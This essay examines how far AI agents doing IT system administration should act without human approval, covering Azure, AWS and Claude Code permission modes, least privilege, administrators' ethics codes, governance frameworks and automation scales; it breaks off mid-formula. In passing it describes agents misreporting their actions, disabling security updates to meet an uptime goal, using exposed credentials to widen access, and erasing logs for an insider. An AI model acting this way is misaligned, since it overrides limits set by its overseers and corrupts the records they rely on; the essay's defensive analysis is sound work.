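# Limits on autonomous AI action in IT system administration

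## What system administrators do, and what changes when an AI agent does it

System administrators keep an organisation's computers, networks and shared services running. They create and close accounts, install updates, make and restore backups, watch for faults, and repair what breaks. Software companies now sell AI agents that do parts of this work. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a command line, and reading the results. With the right permissions, it can search logs, open files, change configurations, restart services and delete data, which covers most of what a human administrator does from a keyboard. Organisations must therefore decide what an agent may do without being asked, what it or a person has to check first, whose private data it may open, and who is responsible for damage caused by its mistakes.

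### The job and its privileges

The University of Colorado Boulder's *Guidelines for System Administrators* (2015) describe a fairly ordinary version of the job. Administrators there write procedures for access control, backup and disaster recovery, and keeping services running through a power cut. Their routine work may include scanning machines for security weaknesses, testing users' passwords against a dictionary, and intercepting network traffic to diagnose faults.

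Almost all of this work requires privileged access, meaning rights beyond an ordinary user's, up to full control of a machine. On Linux, the account with full control is called root, and the file permissions that keep ordinary users out of each other's folders do not restrict it. The job would be nearly impossible without such access. A backup program has to read the files it copies, including personnel records. Someone clearing a jammed mail queue will see who wrote to whom, and perhaps what they wrote. The Colorado guidelines refer to "incidental contact" with users' files, including email, during maintenance and repair. Encryption can keep some data out of an administrator's reach, but no organisation can remove all private data from the job and still expect someone to repair a corrupted mailbox.

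The University of Colorado Boulder generally reserves root accounts for administrators, and it expects each administrator's job description to state which systems that person manages and with what level of access. An AI agent has no job description, so somebody has to define its scope by writing permissions, settings and instructions. Much of the difficulty comes from how those three interact.

### From scripts to agents

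Administrators have always automated routine work with scripts, which are files of commands that a machine runs in order. A backup script might run every night at two, copying the database, compressing the copy and deleting copies older than thirty days. A script does only what its author wrote, so if the backup disk is missing one night, a carelessly written one will still delete the old copies. In 2001 IBM proposed autonomic computing, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat without conscious effort. Administrators would state policies, and the machines would configure, tune, repair and protect themselves. In practice, the self-managing software of that period had more latitude than a script, but it mostly chose among responses that engineers had defined beforehand.

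An agent chooses its steps as it works. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, a guide to the company's Azure SRE Agent, presents this as an advantage over scripts, because the agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another, depending on what it found. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, many software companies' name for operations work.) This is a real advantage, but it removes a safeguard that administrators rarely had to think about. A colleague can read a script before it runs, try it on a spare machine, and expect tonight's commands to match last night's. An agent's commands do not exist until the agent issues them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is no fixed program to analyse, because the agent in effect writes many programs as it goes. Most of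 the checking therefore has to happen while the agent is at work.

Hugging Face's essay *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025) grades AI systems by how much control people give them. The highest level is a model that writes and executes new code. An agent with an unrestricted command line belongs at that level because it can run any script it writes. Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI software, recommended that nobody develop fully autonomous agents but thought semi-autonomous ones might be worth their risks. Companies that make operations products have since built both kinds, often as two settings of one product.

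### One turn of the cycle

According to Anthropic's *Agent loop*, which documents how the company's command-line agent Claude Code works, the model evaluates the request, calls a tool, receives the result, and repeats the cycle until the task is complete.

Suppose a web shop has stopped accepting orders, and someone tells an AI agent to find out why and fix it. The agent's model requests the command `df -h`, which lists how full each disk is. The output shows one disk at 100 per cent, so the model requests a list of the largest folders on that disk. The list points to forty gigabytes of old log files, and the model requests a command to delete them. If the deletion runs, the agent can place a test order to see whether the shop works again.

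Throughout this sequence, the model only produces text, some of it in the form of tool calls. A surrounding program called the harness runs each call and returns the output, so it can check a call before running it. In Claude Code, the harness first runs any hooks, Anthropic's name for small programs that the customer supplies to inspect a call and deny it if necessary. According to Anthropic, the harness also checks deny, ask and allow rules in that order, and the first match decides. If no rule covers the call, the outcome depends largely on the session's mode. In Manual mode, Anthropic says, a built-in set of read-only commands runs without approval, while commands that can modify the system wait for a person to approve them. In the web shop example, the agent would probably read the log files on its own and then wait for approval.

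### Assistant and autonomous operator

An assistant investigates and proposes changes, while a person decides on each change and starts it. An autonomous operator decides on changes and makes them itself, while people supervise from a distance or review the results later. Microsoft's *Run Modes* illustrates the difference with two nearly identical tasks. In Review mode, Azure SRE Agent finds that a production web application is slow because it is short of memory. The agent proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and shows Approve and Deny buttons. In Autonomous mode, the agent finds a slow application on a staging system, where staff test changes before release. It restarts the application and then reports that it has done so.

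The diagnosis and the remedy are the same in both cases, but only in one does a person see the proposal in time to reject it. How much that person can contribute depends on what the agent shows them. In a longer example from Microsoft, an alert fires at 3:47 in the morning. The agent reports memory at 94 per cent and climbing, no recent deployment, and a past incident that a restart resolved. An engineer woken to review the proposed restart would be judging it on evidence the agent had selected. After the restart, memory falls to 42 per cent and the agent marks the incident as resolved. But a restart lowers memory use whatever made it climb, so the agent's final check confirms only that the symptom has gone, and the alert will return if the application leaks memory.

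Microsoft already runs such agents on a large scale. Its *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 of the company's internal services use the product, which has processed over 1.5 million incidents and resolved "up to 50%" of them without human intervention. These are a seller's figures in an announcement of a free trial. Microsoft does not define "incident" or "resolved" there, and "up to 50%" could be the rate for the best service or the average one.

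### Modes and defaults in current products

Azure SRE Agent's role depends on settings that are easy to misread. A new agent's global mode defaults to Review, but it applies only where no more specific mode is set. Incident response plans, which tell the agent how to handle a class of alerts, have their own mode, and so do scheduled tasks. Microsoft lists the default for both as Autonomous. Under these documented defaults, a customer who has read that new agents start in Review mode, and who writes a response plan without changing its autonomy level, will have an agent that acts autonomously on alerts that arrive when nobody is watching. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, but the customer has to select it.

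The company also advises new customers to stay in Review for two to four weeks and then switch to Autonomous for the kinds of action they always approve. This advice is sensible if the person clicking Approve was judging each proposal, but much less so if they had stopped reading them.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, first offered its DevOps Agent as a tool for investigation. It advised customers who wrote their own permissions for the agent to grant only read access. On 25 August 2026, AWS's *What's new* announced "directed actions", which are changes that an operator explicitly asks the agent to make. They are off by default. Once a customer turns them on, the agent's run pauses at each proposed change. AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes the message that returns a person's approval or rejection so that the run can resume. AWS logs every approval under the name of the operator who gave it.

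*I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) describes an engineer's test of this on two staged faults, three days after the launch. In the first, a missing firewall rule had cut an application off from its database. The agent found the fault and drew up a plan, but could not carry it out because the necessary operation was not on AWS's list of supported actions. In the second, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval, and once Takayama gave it, the route was added and the application recovered. Two staged faults can't show how often the agent's plans are right, but they do confirm that the approval step works as AWS describes it. For changes to AWS resources, the product is an assistant that needs a person's approval, and AWS documents no setting to skip that step.

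Claude Code's default has shifted towards autonomy. In addition to Manual mode, it has an auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the person's place and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto became the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in version 2.1.283; before that, it was the starting mode only on certain subscription plans. A user who never opens the settings now starts with something much closer to an autonomous operator than to an assistant, unless their organisation has turned auto mode off.

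### What can be undone, and where

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state without unacceptable effort or disruption. An administrator can remove a route after adding it, and can return a changed setting to its old value if someone recorded that value. Whether a deletion is reversible depends mostly on whether a good backup exists, so a command that is easy to undo on one machine can be ruinous on another.

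Makers of agent software tend to classify actions by whether they read, write or delete. GitLab's software development platform groups tools this way and lets an administrator set each one to allow, ask or deny, according to *Agent tool governance*. Both cloud companies place special limits on deletion. Azure SRE Agent never runs the Azure command line's delete and remove commands, according to Microsoft, and sends the user to the web portal instead. AWS's agent refuses to delete resources even after an operator has approved it. The reason, according to Takayama, is that people should delete resources with their own credentials.

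Verbs are only a rough guide, though, because overwriting a configuration file or emptying a log can destroy as much as a deletion. In Azure's Review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for infrastructure operations. Microsoft notes that the agent may send emails, post to the chat service Teams and query outside data sources on its own reasoning, unless the customer adds further rules. By default, then, the agent needs a person's approval for a restart that causes a minute of downtime, but not for an email that can't be recalled.

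Reading a file can also do harm that can't be undone. Harnesses class commands such as `cat`, which prints the contents of a file, as safe because they don't change the machine. But if the file contains someone's letter, disclosing it is about as irreversible for that person as anything an administrator does. The products partly account for this. Azure SRE Agent blocks all commands to Key Vault, the service where customers keep passwords and keys. Microsoft also built a read-only version of the agent into the portal of its Azure Container Apps service. According to a post on Microsoft's *azure sre agent* page, this version states what it would look at and asks for approval before it reads anything, and it sees only what the user could already see. The ordinary version immediately runs any read command that its permissions allow.

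Where an agent acts matters as well as what it does. A production system is the live one that customers or staff depend on, and a test environment is a copy on which mistakes do little harm. Microsoft's recommendations reflect this difference, with Autonomous mode for staging and Review for production. The distinction protects production only if the two environments are separate. If a test server holds a password for the live database, an agent looking for a way to finish its task could use that password to reach production.

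### Least privilege and enforced limits

An agent's mode determines whether it asks before acting, while its permissions determine what it can reach. The long-standing principle for permissions is least privilege, which means giving an account only the rights its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Azure SRE Agent starts with read access, and the customer grants more by assigning roles. Microsoft suggests starting with a single resource and reserves rights over a whole subscription, the container for everything a team runs, for development and testing. But even an agent with a narrow role can gain more access. According to the Learn site edition of Microsoft's *Run modes*, an agent that lacks a permission prompts for temporary access to act on the user's behalf, so a hurried engineer can widen the limits with a click.

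The least privilege a general-purpose agent needs is hard to specify in advance because it depends on what the user asks for. A phone app's developer, by contrast, can list the app's permissions before anyone installs it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab that the work is done. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the right set of permissions changes.

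AWS avoids this by waiting until there is a specific operation to authorise. The role its agent uses for changes is very broad, covering nearly everything except the services that manage accounts and identities, but it only sets the most the agent can be allowed to do. For each approved action, Takayama explains, AWS issues temporary credentials that are valid only for that operation on the resources involved. This requires a person to decide every time, and an autonomous operator has no such approval step at which to narrow its rights.

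A limit can be a written instruction or an enforced restriction. Typing "Do not touch the production database" into a prompt is an instruction, while removing the account's right to write to that database enforces the limit. Anthropic makes this distinction for Claude Code, saying that instructions in the prompt, or in the file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads, shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the harness allows. Training has the same weakness as instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a model trained never to do something will refrain with some probability that depends on its input and context, and that a monitor that is right 99 per cent of the time leaves the other 1 per cent for an attacker to exploit. Even without an attacker, an agent with that error rate would get the forbidden choice wrong about ten times in a thousand. The classifier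 in Claude Code's auto mode is partly an enforced limit, because the harness reliably blocks whatever the classifier rejects, but the classifier is itself a model and can misjudge.

Enforced limits fail when they do not cover what their author intended. In Claude Code, an ask rule overrides an allow rule. In Azure SRE Agent, according to Microsoft's *Tool access policies*, an allow rule overrides an ask rule, and any user can add an allow rule for a single conversation to skip an approval that an administrator required. In Autonomous mode, the Azure harness automatically approves actions under an ask rule. An administrator who carried the rule "ask before deployments" from one product to the other would have no reason to expect these differences.

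Rules that match command patterns also have gaps. A customer of Azure SRE Agent can deny every shell command that contains "delete", but Microsoft warns that shell patterns do not match the tool that runs Python code, so a deletion written as a Python script would need its own rule. If the agent's account has no permission to delete, the deletion fails whichever tool the agent uses.

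## Rules of privacy and conduct, from professional codes to guidelines for agents

Permissions can't govern everything an account has to be able to do. For example, no permission separates copying a mailbox for a backup from reading the emails in it. Human administrators have had this problem for decades, and their profession has handled it mostly with written rules of conduct. Those rules are good evidence of what administrators and their employers think they owe the people whose data they hold. Developers, universities and governments have recently written rules for AI agents too, keeping some of the old duties and dropping others.

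### The administrators' code of ethics

SAGE, the System Administrators Guild, approved the System Administrators' Code of Ethics in 2003. USENIX, a computing association that publishes the code, and LOPSA, the League of Professional System Administrators, co-signed it in 2006. Administrators promise to access private information "only when it is necessary in the course of my technical duties", and to keep what they learn confidential, however they learned it. They promise to be open about their competence and the impact of their mistakes, and to ask for help when they need it. They also promise to communicate with management, users and colleagues, and to protect the integrity, reliability and availability of their systems.

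The privacy test is whether access is necessary, so the ability to open a mailbox does not justify opening it. But administrators usually apply this test alone, while trying to fix a fault. LOPSA's *Sys Admin Access to Information and the Code of Ethics* describes a training course in Phoenix where administrators worked through ethical scenarios, many of them about email. The class easily thought of reasons to open people's mail, but almost all of them were matters of expediency, and every scenario had a solution that did not involve reading anything confidential. For instance, if a user complains that attachments vanish, the administrator can send a test message along the same route.

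These scenarios show how strictly LOPSA reads the word "necessary". Opening a message isn't necessary just because it's the quickest way to find a fault. The scenarios were classroom exercises, so they don't show how often administrators snoop.

A code of ethics does not establish whether administrators follow it. David Parter, then on SAGE's executive committee, discussed an earlier version of the code in USENIX's *Sysadmin Ethics* (2000). Friends had told him it helped them explain to managers why they would not carry out an order, but he offered no evidence that it changed anyone's behaviour. He thought SAGE's planned certification should test applicants' knowledge of the code but not judge their ethics, because administrators, users and managers did not yet agree on the ethics of the job. In his view, even whether an administrator may disclose a user's email depended on who would receive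 it, why, and what the site's policy was.

### Jisc's charter

Andrew Cormack's *Suggested Charter for System Administrators* gives administrators specific rules on privacy. He wrote it for Jisc, which runs the network connecting British universities, and he suggests that institutions make it part of administrators' job descriptions. To keep systems running, an administrator may record network traffic, examine relevant files, rename them and change their permissions. To enforce policy, such as a ban on certain websites, the administrator may examine files only if users have been told about the monitoring or have given permission. If a file's owner has encrypted it, the administrator must not try to read it without specific authorisation from the owner or the Head of IT.

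Cormack also says that administrators should move or rename a user's file instead of deleting it, and should tell the user what they changed and why as soon as possible. Destroying information requires individual authorisation. An administrator who is unsure about their authority should stop and seek advice immediately.

He also recommends that organisations consider secure audit logs, oversight by a colleague, or separation of duties, which divides a sensitive operation so that no one person controls all of it. The code of ethics has no equivalent. Because these safeguards work even if the administrator is dishonest, they are the easiest part of the charter to apply to an agent.

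### Purpose and minimum in data protection law

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Cormack lists among the relevant laws, contains two principles close to the administrators' own test. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not later use it in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation requires it to process only the personal data necessary for those purposes.

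A mail server's delivery logs show who wrote to whom and when. An administrator may search them to find out why messages arrive late. Using the same logs to tell a manager which employees have been writing to a trade union serves a different purpose, even though the administrator already has access to them. The principles bind the organisation whether a person or an agent runs the search. But with an agent, the manager can make the second request by adding a sentence to a prompt, and no administrator is there to object.

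### What the new rules ask of agents

Rules for agents concentrate on access and approval. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles in a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda for AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Their version of least privilege is stricter than the traditional one. An agent's access rights should fit its current task and change with it, and any increase needs explicit authorisation. They accept that people cannot approve every step of a long task, so they ask for human decisions at defined points, which deployers should choose according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. An agent that proves reliable can be given more freedom.

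IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes four levels of human involvement:

- A person reviews and approves every action.
- The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database.
- It needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database.
- It needs no approval, though people may audit its work afterwards.

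Agents range from assistants at the first level to autonomous operators at the last. IMDA also wants organisations to check the people who approve agents' requests by tracking how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond, since someone who approves every request within two seconds probably isn't reading them.

University IT departments have written plainer guidelines for their staff. Stanford University's *Responsible Agentic AI* recommends read-only access unless the task needs more, a trial run where the tool offers one, and a person's confirmation before deletions or permission changes. The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots* tells staff not to let an agent make any system change unsupervised, which, read literally, rules out autonomous operators there.

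Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) lists human control as its first principle, particularly before high-stakes decisions. Its example was Claude Code, which at the time had to ask a person before modifying code or systems. Claude Code's terminal sessions now start in auto mode, so the default setting is a better guide to what a customer gets than the framework, which is still useful as a statement of aims.

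The sharpest disagreement is over how much power an agent should have. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. According to Bengio and colleagues, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has directed deployers to prohibit agents from using administrator privileges. Letting an agent repair production servers is hard to reconcile with the agencies' recommendation, and letting it do so as root plainly violates the Chinese directive. Microsoft already uses its own agent widely, and it seems unlikely that all of that work is low-risk.

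Very little of this is binding. Singapore's framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. In the United States, the national standards institute, NIST (2026), has released a concept paper on identifying and authorising agents, which the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists as open for comment.

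Bengio and colleagues find that governments and companies are converging on the same principles. The agreement is real, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the institutions involved overlap. IMDA had a seat on the Consensus's steering committee and staffed much of its secretariat, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft contributed. The companion report then cites IMDA's framework and those companies' documents as examples of convergence.

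### Which duties carry over

The duty of necessity changes most between the professional code and guidance for agents. The code tells administrators which files to leave closed even though they could open them, while least privilege reduces the number they could open. LOPSA recognises the difference, noting that administrators sometimes have access they do not need and should not use. Guidance for agents relies mainly on limiting access, which works well if the task is narrow. It helps much less with an agent that repairs mail servers, because the agent needs access to the whole mail store and somebody still has to decide which messages it may open. Vermont comes closest to the code's necessity test by telling staff to watch for an agent that reads data they didn't specify, but this catches the agent only after it has read the data.

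The duty to preserve data carries over to agents more easily, and an organisation can enforce it better on an agent than on a person. A harness could replace every delete command with a move to an archive, much as Cormack advises people to do by hand. For the web shop with a full disk, the archive would have to be on another disk, or the move would free no space. The six agencies want a person to approve system resets and deletions of critical records before they happen. In a July follow-up, Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also calls for ways to halt an agent and, where necessary, reverse its actions.

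System integrity involves more than preserving files. The agencies give the example of an agent that is meant to maximise uptime and disables security updates because they require reboots. The agent meets its goal, but an administrator bound by the code would have to weigh availability against integrity, and would presumably install the updates at night.

An agent can produce an account of its mistakes, but the agencies are wary of relying on it. They warn that developers typically train models to produce text that people rate highly, not to recognise when a question is beyond their knowledge. An agent may also misrepresent its own actions, so the agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare its reports with the system's logs. The logs have to be the primary record of what an agent did, rather than a backup to the duty of honesty, as they are for a human administrator.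 Stanford also says people should disclose when an agent has significantly influenced their work, a duty the old code did not need.

The agencies recommend almost the same rule as Cormack's, that agents stop when unsure and refer the case to a person. This depends on the agent noticing that it is uncertain, and the agencies doubt that models do so reliably. Probably for that reason, they also say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. A fixed list covers only the dangerous actions that someone thought of in advance, so for any others the organisation still relies on the agent to notice when it is uncertain.

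Communication is the least developed part of the new rules. Under Jisc's charter, an administrator who moves a user's file must tell that user. An agent normally reports to whoever gave it the task, who may be someone else. Anthropic's framework, for example, describes a live to-do list that lets the person running Claude Code follow its plan, but the owner of a file the agent moved would not see that list. Bengio and colleagues include affected outsiders among those who should be able to understand an agent's decisions, but this does not require notifying them. Fixing this would not be hard, since a harness that records every change could also notify the owner of each file.

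A second agent can check the first, much as a colleague would. The six agencies recommend this for some purposes, and for high-stakes actions they want a person's approval as well as agreement among agents. A second agent is a weaker check than a colleague if both agents run on the same model, because they may well make the same mistake. Separation of duties carries over to agents better. The agencies suggest dividing the work among agents that read, agents that act and agents that coordinate, and giving none of them write access to the logs. An agent with root access to a machine can rewrite any log on it, so the logs have to be kept somewhere the agent has no rights.

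A log also has to show who acted. Vermont warns that agents use their user's account by default, so the log may attribute an agent's deletion to the employee whose account it used. NIST's *Back to the Future* recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

### When reading a file discloses it

When an administrator reads a file, its contents normally go no further. When an agent reads a file, the harness passes the text to a model, and unless the organisation runs the model itself, the text goes to the company that does. Jisc's charter treats examining a file and disclosing it as separate acts and restricts disclosure much more tightly, but an agent that uses an outside model discloses a file by examining it.

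Stanford warns that outside services may store the data they receive or use it to improve their models, depending on their terms. Even Vermont's approved vendors keep the right to retain and review prompts and outputs for security reasons. A good contract can limit what the vendor does with the text, and Cormack already expects organisations that use outside services to ensure that the provider controls its own administrators. But even with a good contract, the agent may not need to read the file at all.

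An agent often doesn't need to read a file's contents. To choose which old logs to delete from the web shop's server, it needs only their names, sizes and dates, which it can get without opening them. If it does need to look inside, it can use a command such as `grep` to select the lines containing the word "error", so that only those lines reach the model. Printing the whole file is the same kind of shortcut that the class in Phoenix kept proposing.

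### Secrets that stay behind

If the agent opens a configuration file to see which database the shop uses, and the file contains the database password, the password becomes part of the text the model is working from. It probably also enters the harness's record of the session, and perhaps the provider's records and any notes the agent keeps between tasks. An administrator who glimpses a password is likely to forget it. NIST points out that keys and tokens already lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that copies them into its own records creates more places where a thief could find them.

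Anthropic is similarly concerned that an agent might learn of one department's confidential plans and mention them while helping another. The code of ethics would require a person in that position to keep quiet. With an agent, it is safer to clear its memory between tasks, and Stanford advises staff to disable or limit memory where they can.

Logs are harder to deal with, because an audit trail should record everything the agent did to keep it accountable, while data minimisation calls for keeping as little personal data as possible. Bengio and colleagues cite Google as recognising that logs may hold sensitive inputs and so need their own protection. A harness can blank out strings that look like passwords before it saves them, but it will miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. NIST favours credentials that expire quickly, so that a leaked one soon becomes useless. If a log contains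 a medical letter, neither measure helps, because the letter stays sensitive for as long as any copy exists.

### Nothing to lose

Cormack warns administrators that their employer is likely to treat misuse of their privileges as gross misconduct, but an agent has no job or professional reputation to lose. An organisation can paste the code of ethics into the agent's prompt, where it is only a written instruction. Vermont holds the user responsible for everything an AI system does, because the system itself cannot be held accountable. The sanction then falls on someone who may not have seen the action before it happened. A later section covers how the law divides responsibility.

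An agent is presumably free of some temptations, since it has no grudge against its manager and no curiosity about a colleague's salary. But convenience tempted the class in Phoenix, and a system that works towards a goal is at least as exposed to that. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited rights may gain more by exploiting a weakness or using credentials that someone left exposed. Testing is needed to establish how often current agents do this.

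Parter's friends used the code to refuse orders, and that function may be the hardest to replace. The six agencies describe a malicious insider who asks an agent to install a security patch on every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. A human administrator might have asked why the logs had to be deleted. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which works even if the agent detects nothing wrong.

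### Finding wrongdoing by accident

Suppose a finance manager asks an agent to free up space on a file server, and the agent comes across two sets of invoices for the same work with different totals. A human administrator under Jisc's charter would have to keep what they saw confidential, unless it seemed to indicate an operational problem or a breach of policy or the law. In that case, the administrator may take it to the Head of IT, or to a senior manager if the Head of IT isn't appropriate, and that person decides whether to investigate.

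An agent would ordinarily report to the finance manager, who may have written the invoices. If the agent mentions them in its summary, it could warn the culprit. If it emails the police, it may be accusing someone of fraud when the invoices are only a draft and its corrected version. The agencies' advice to stop and refer uncertain cases to a human reviewer doesn't settle who should review them when the suspect is the person giving the instructions. Vermont requires a person to supervise any output that could affect a human being, which includes an accusation of fraud. The software won't necessarily enforce this requirement. Azure SRE Agent, for example, is free to send email.

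Cormack's rule seems the best starting point, provided the organisation names the recipient in advance and chooses someone independent of whoever set the task. The agent would report the file's location and the reason for concern, and would not look for more evidence. Even so, an agent that opened 10,000 files a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand would send ten false suspicions about colleagues every day. If the organisation comes to rely on those reports, it is using disk maintenance to monitor staff, which under Jisc's charter it may not do without telling them first.

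## Theory of the two roles, and of when to check before acting

The guidelines for agents mostly agree that a person should approve the riskier actions, but they don't explain how to tell which actions are riskier or how many requests one person can answer carefully. Engineers have studied both questions since the 1970s, mainly in undersea vehicles, process plants and aircraft.

Suppose that at 3 a.m. a mail server's disk is 97 per cent full and still filling. An AI agent with root access has three ways to make room. It can compress old log files, which frees a little space and destroys nothing. It can delete old mail, which frees far more but may be permanent. Or it can enlarge the disk, which the organisation rents from a cloud provider. That adds to the monthly bill, and providers generally don't let customers shrink a disk afterwards.

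### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Later engineers remember them mostly for a scale of ten levels of automation, which usually appears in this shortened form:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
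3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The line between an assistant and an autonomous operator falls between levels 5 and 6. At both levels, the engineer on call gets a message on her phone proposing to compress the logs. If she sleeps through it, the agent does nothing at level 5 but compresses the logs at level 6. Level 6 is therefore a poor safeguard at night, because it relies on someone objecting in time. On this scale, Azure SRE Agent's Review mode is at level 5 and its Autonomous mode is at level 7.

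A single number can't show how the level of automation varies within a task, though. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An organisation could let the agent find out by itself what is filling the disk, leave the choice of remedy to the engineer, and have the agent carry it out. The paper's criteria for setting the levels start with the effects on the person, including workload, awareness of what the system is doing, complacency and loss of skill. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong action come second, although an IT manager choosing a mode would probably start with these.

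*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment with intermediate levels of this kind. These levels leave people part of the job, in the hope that they will stay aware of what is going on and cope better if they have to take over.

On a mail server, an agent that is autonomous only in gathering and analyzing information can't delete any mail, but it can read all of it.

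### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, has a newer scale with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. "Operator" there means the human user at the lowest level of agent autonomy, which is nearly the opposite of an autonomous operator.

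An engineer acting as an operator works at the terminal while the agent suggests commands. A collaborator divides the job with the agent, and might go through the mail store while the agent compresses logs. A consultant leaves the work to the agent but tells it which mail the organisation still needs. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password, or has reached an action that requires a signature. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

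The same level number means different degrees of autonomy on different scales. At Sheridan and Verplank's level 4 the computer can only make a suggestion, while at the Knight Institute's level 4 the agent does most of the job alone. An organisation that writes "nothing above level 4" into its policy has to name the scale.

The essay treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every action, and a simple one can run unsupervised if its task is narrow enough. The essay recommends the lowest level of autonomy for high-stakes expert work where a lack of human involvement could have legal consequences. It also proposes that an outside body issue certificates capping an agent's level of autonomy for a given model, set of tools and environment. Adding a tool that can alter a database would invalidate the certificate.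 Administration agents often gain tools, so their makers would have to renew certificates frequently, although the essay allows a faster procedure for minor changes.

### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the longer argument for Hugging Face's advice against fully autonomous agents, meaning those that write and run their own code. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research papers and product marketing and sorted the benefits and risks they found under 14 values, such as accuracy, efficiency and privacy. Autonomy can improve efficiency if the system is accurate. Risks to privacy, safety and security grow as people hand over more control, and they found "no clear benefit" in handing over all of it.

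Their main reason is that at lower levels, developers decide which code an agent can run, so they can block whole classes of action in advance. If the mail server's agent has only one tool for compressing logs and another for enlarging the disk, it can't delete mail. But an agent with a root command line can write a command that no developer anticipated. Errors also build on each other. An agent that mistakes a mail folder for a set of duplicates may delete it, then delete the backup that contained the only other copy.

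Mitchell and colleagues recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The case is a good argument for getting independent evidence before an irreversible act. It applies much more strongly to deleting mail than to compressing logs, because compression can be reversed.

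Their analysis draws on other people's work and includes no measurements, so it can't show how the risks compare with those of a tired human administrator. The definition is also awkward for command-line agents. An agent that writes its own commands counts as fully autonomous because it creates new code, even if it runs each command only after an engineer has approved it. The argument is about people losing control, which the engineer in this case still has.

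### The case for letting the agent act

One can think the agent should do something about this disk without defending full autonomy in general. An engineer who works 40 hours a week covers less than a quarter of its 168 hours. Round-the-clock cover therefore takes at least five people, even if nobody falls ill or goes on holiday. A small organisation has no such team, so if the agent doesn't act at 3 a.m., perhaps nobody will until eight.

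The agent also has the advantage of being unaffected by hunger and lack of sleep. Mitchell and colleagues accept this but add that language models are inconsistent for other reasons.

The case for automatic action on grounds of speed depends on how quickly the fault develops. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) argued that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. She wrote that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. When a process can safely keep running for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening.

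A nearly full disk could be either kind of fault, and the agent can tell which by reading the free space twice, a few minutes apart. If 30 gigabytes remain and the server writes one gigabyte an hour, the engineer can sleep until morning. If a faulty program is writing a gigabyte a minute, the disk will be full by half past three. Even then, a mail server normally refuses new messages with a temporary error, and the sending servers keep trying, usually for days. Most of the mail would arrive late, which is a nuisance but a weak reason to delete anyone's mail overnight.

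According to the Knight Institute's essay, full autonomy is defensible in two situations. One is a closed environment where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world, which rules out a production mail server. The other is a task where human involvement demonstrably makes the result worse. That might be true of a task that requires waking an engineer at 3 a.m., since Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they had time but less effective under pressure. A sensible division would be for the agent to compress the logs at night and for a rested person to decide about the mail at nine in the morning.

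### "Least autonomy"

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes an extension of least privilege that deals with what happens when the permissions of several agents combine. It is not a rule about how often an agent must ask before acting, although its name suggests one.

Suppose a human resources agent keeps a list of people who have left the organisation, and the mail server's agent deletes the mailbox of everyone on it. The human resources agent has no right to delete mail, but if it adds the wrong name, a current employee loses a mailbox. Someone who reviewed the two agents' accounts separately might find nothing wrong with either.

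To find such combinations, Parisel arranges an organisation's resources as a tree that branches from the whole organisation into departments, teams and individual resources. The distance between two actions depends on where their branches meet. If they meet at depth D, counting the top as 0, the distance is

2^−(2D+1) × F,

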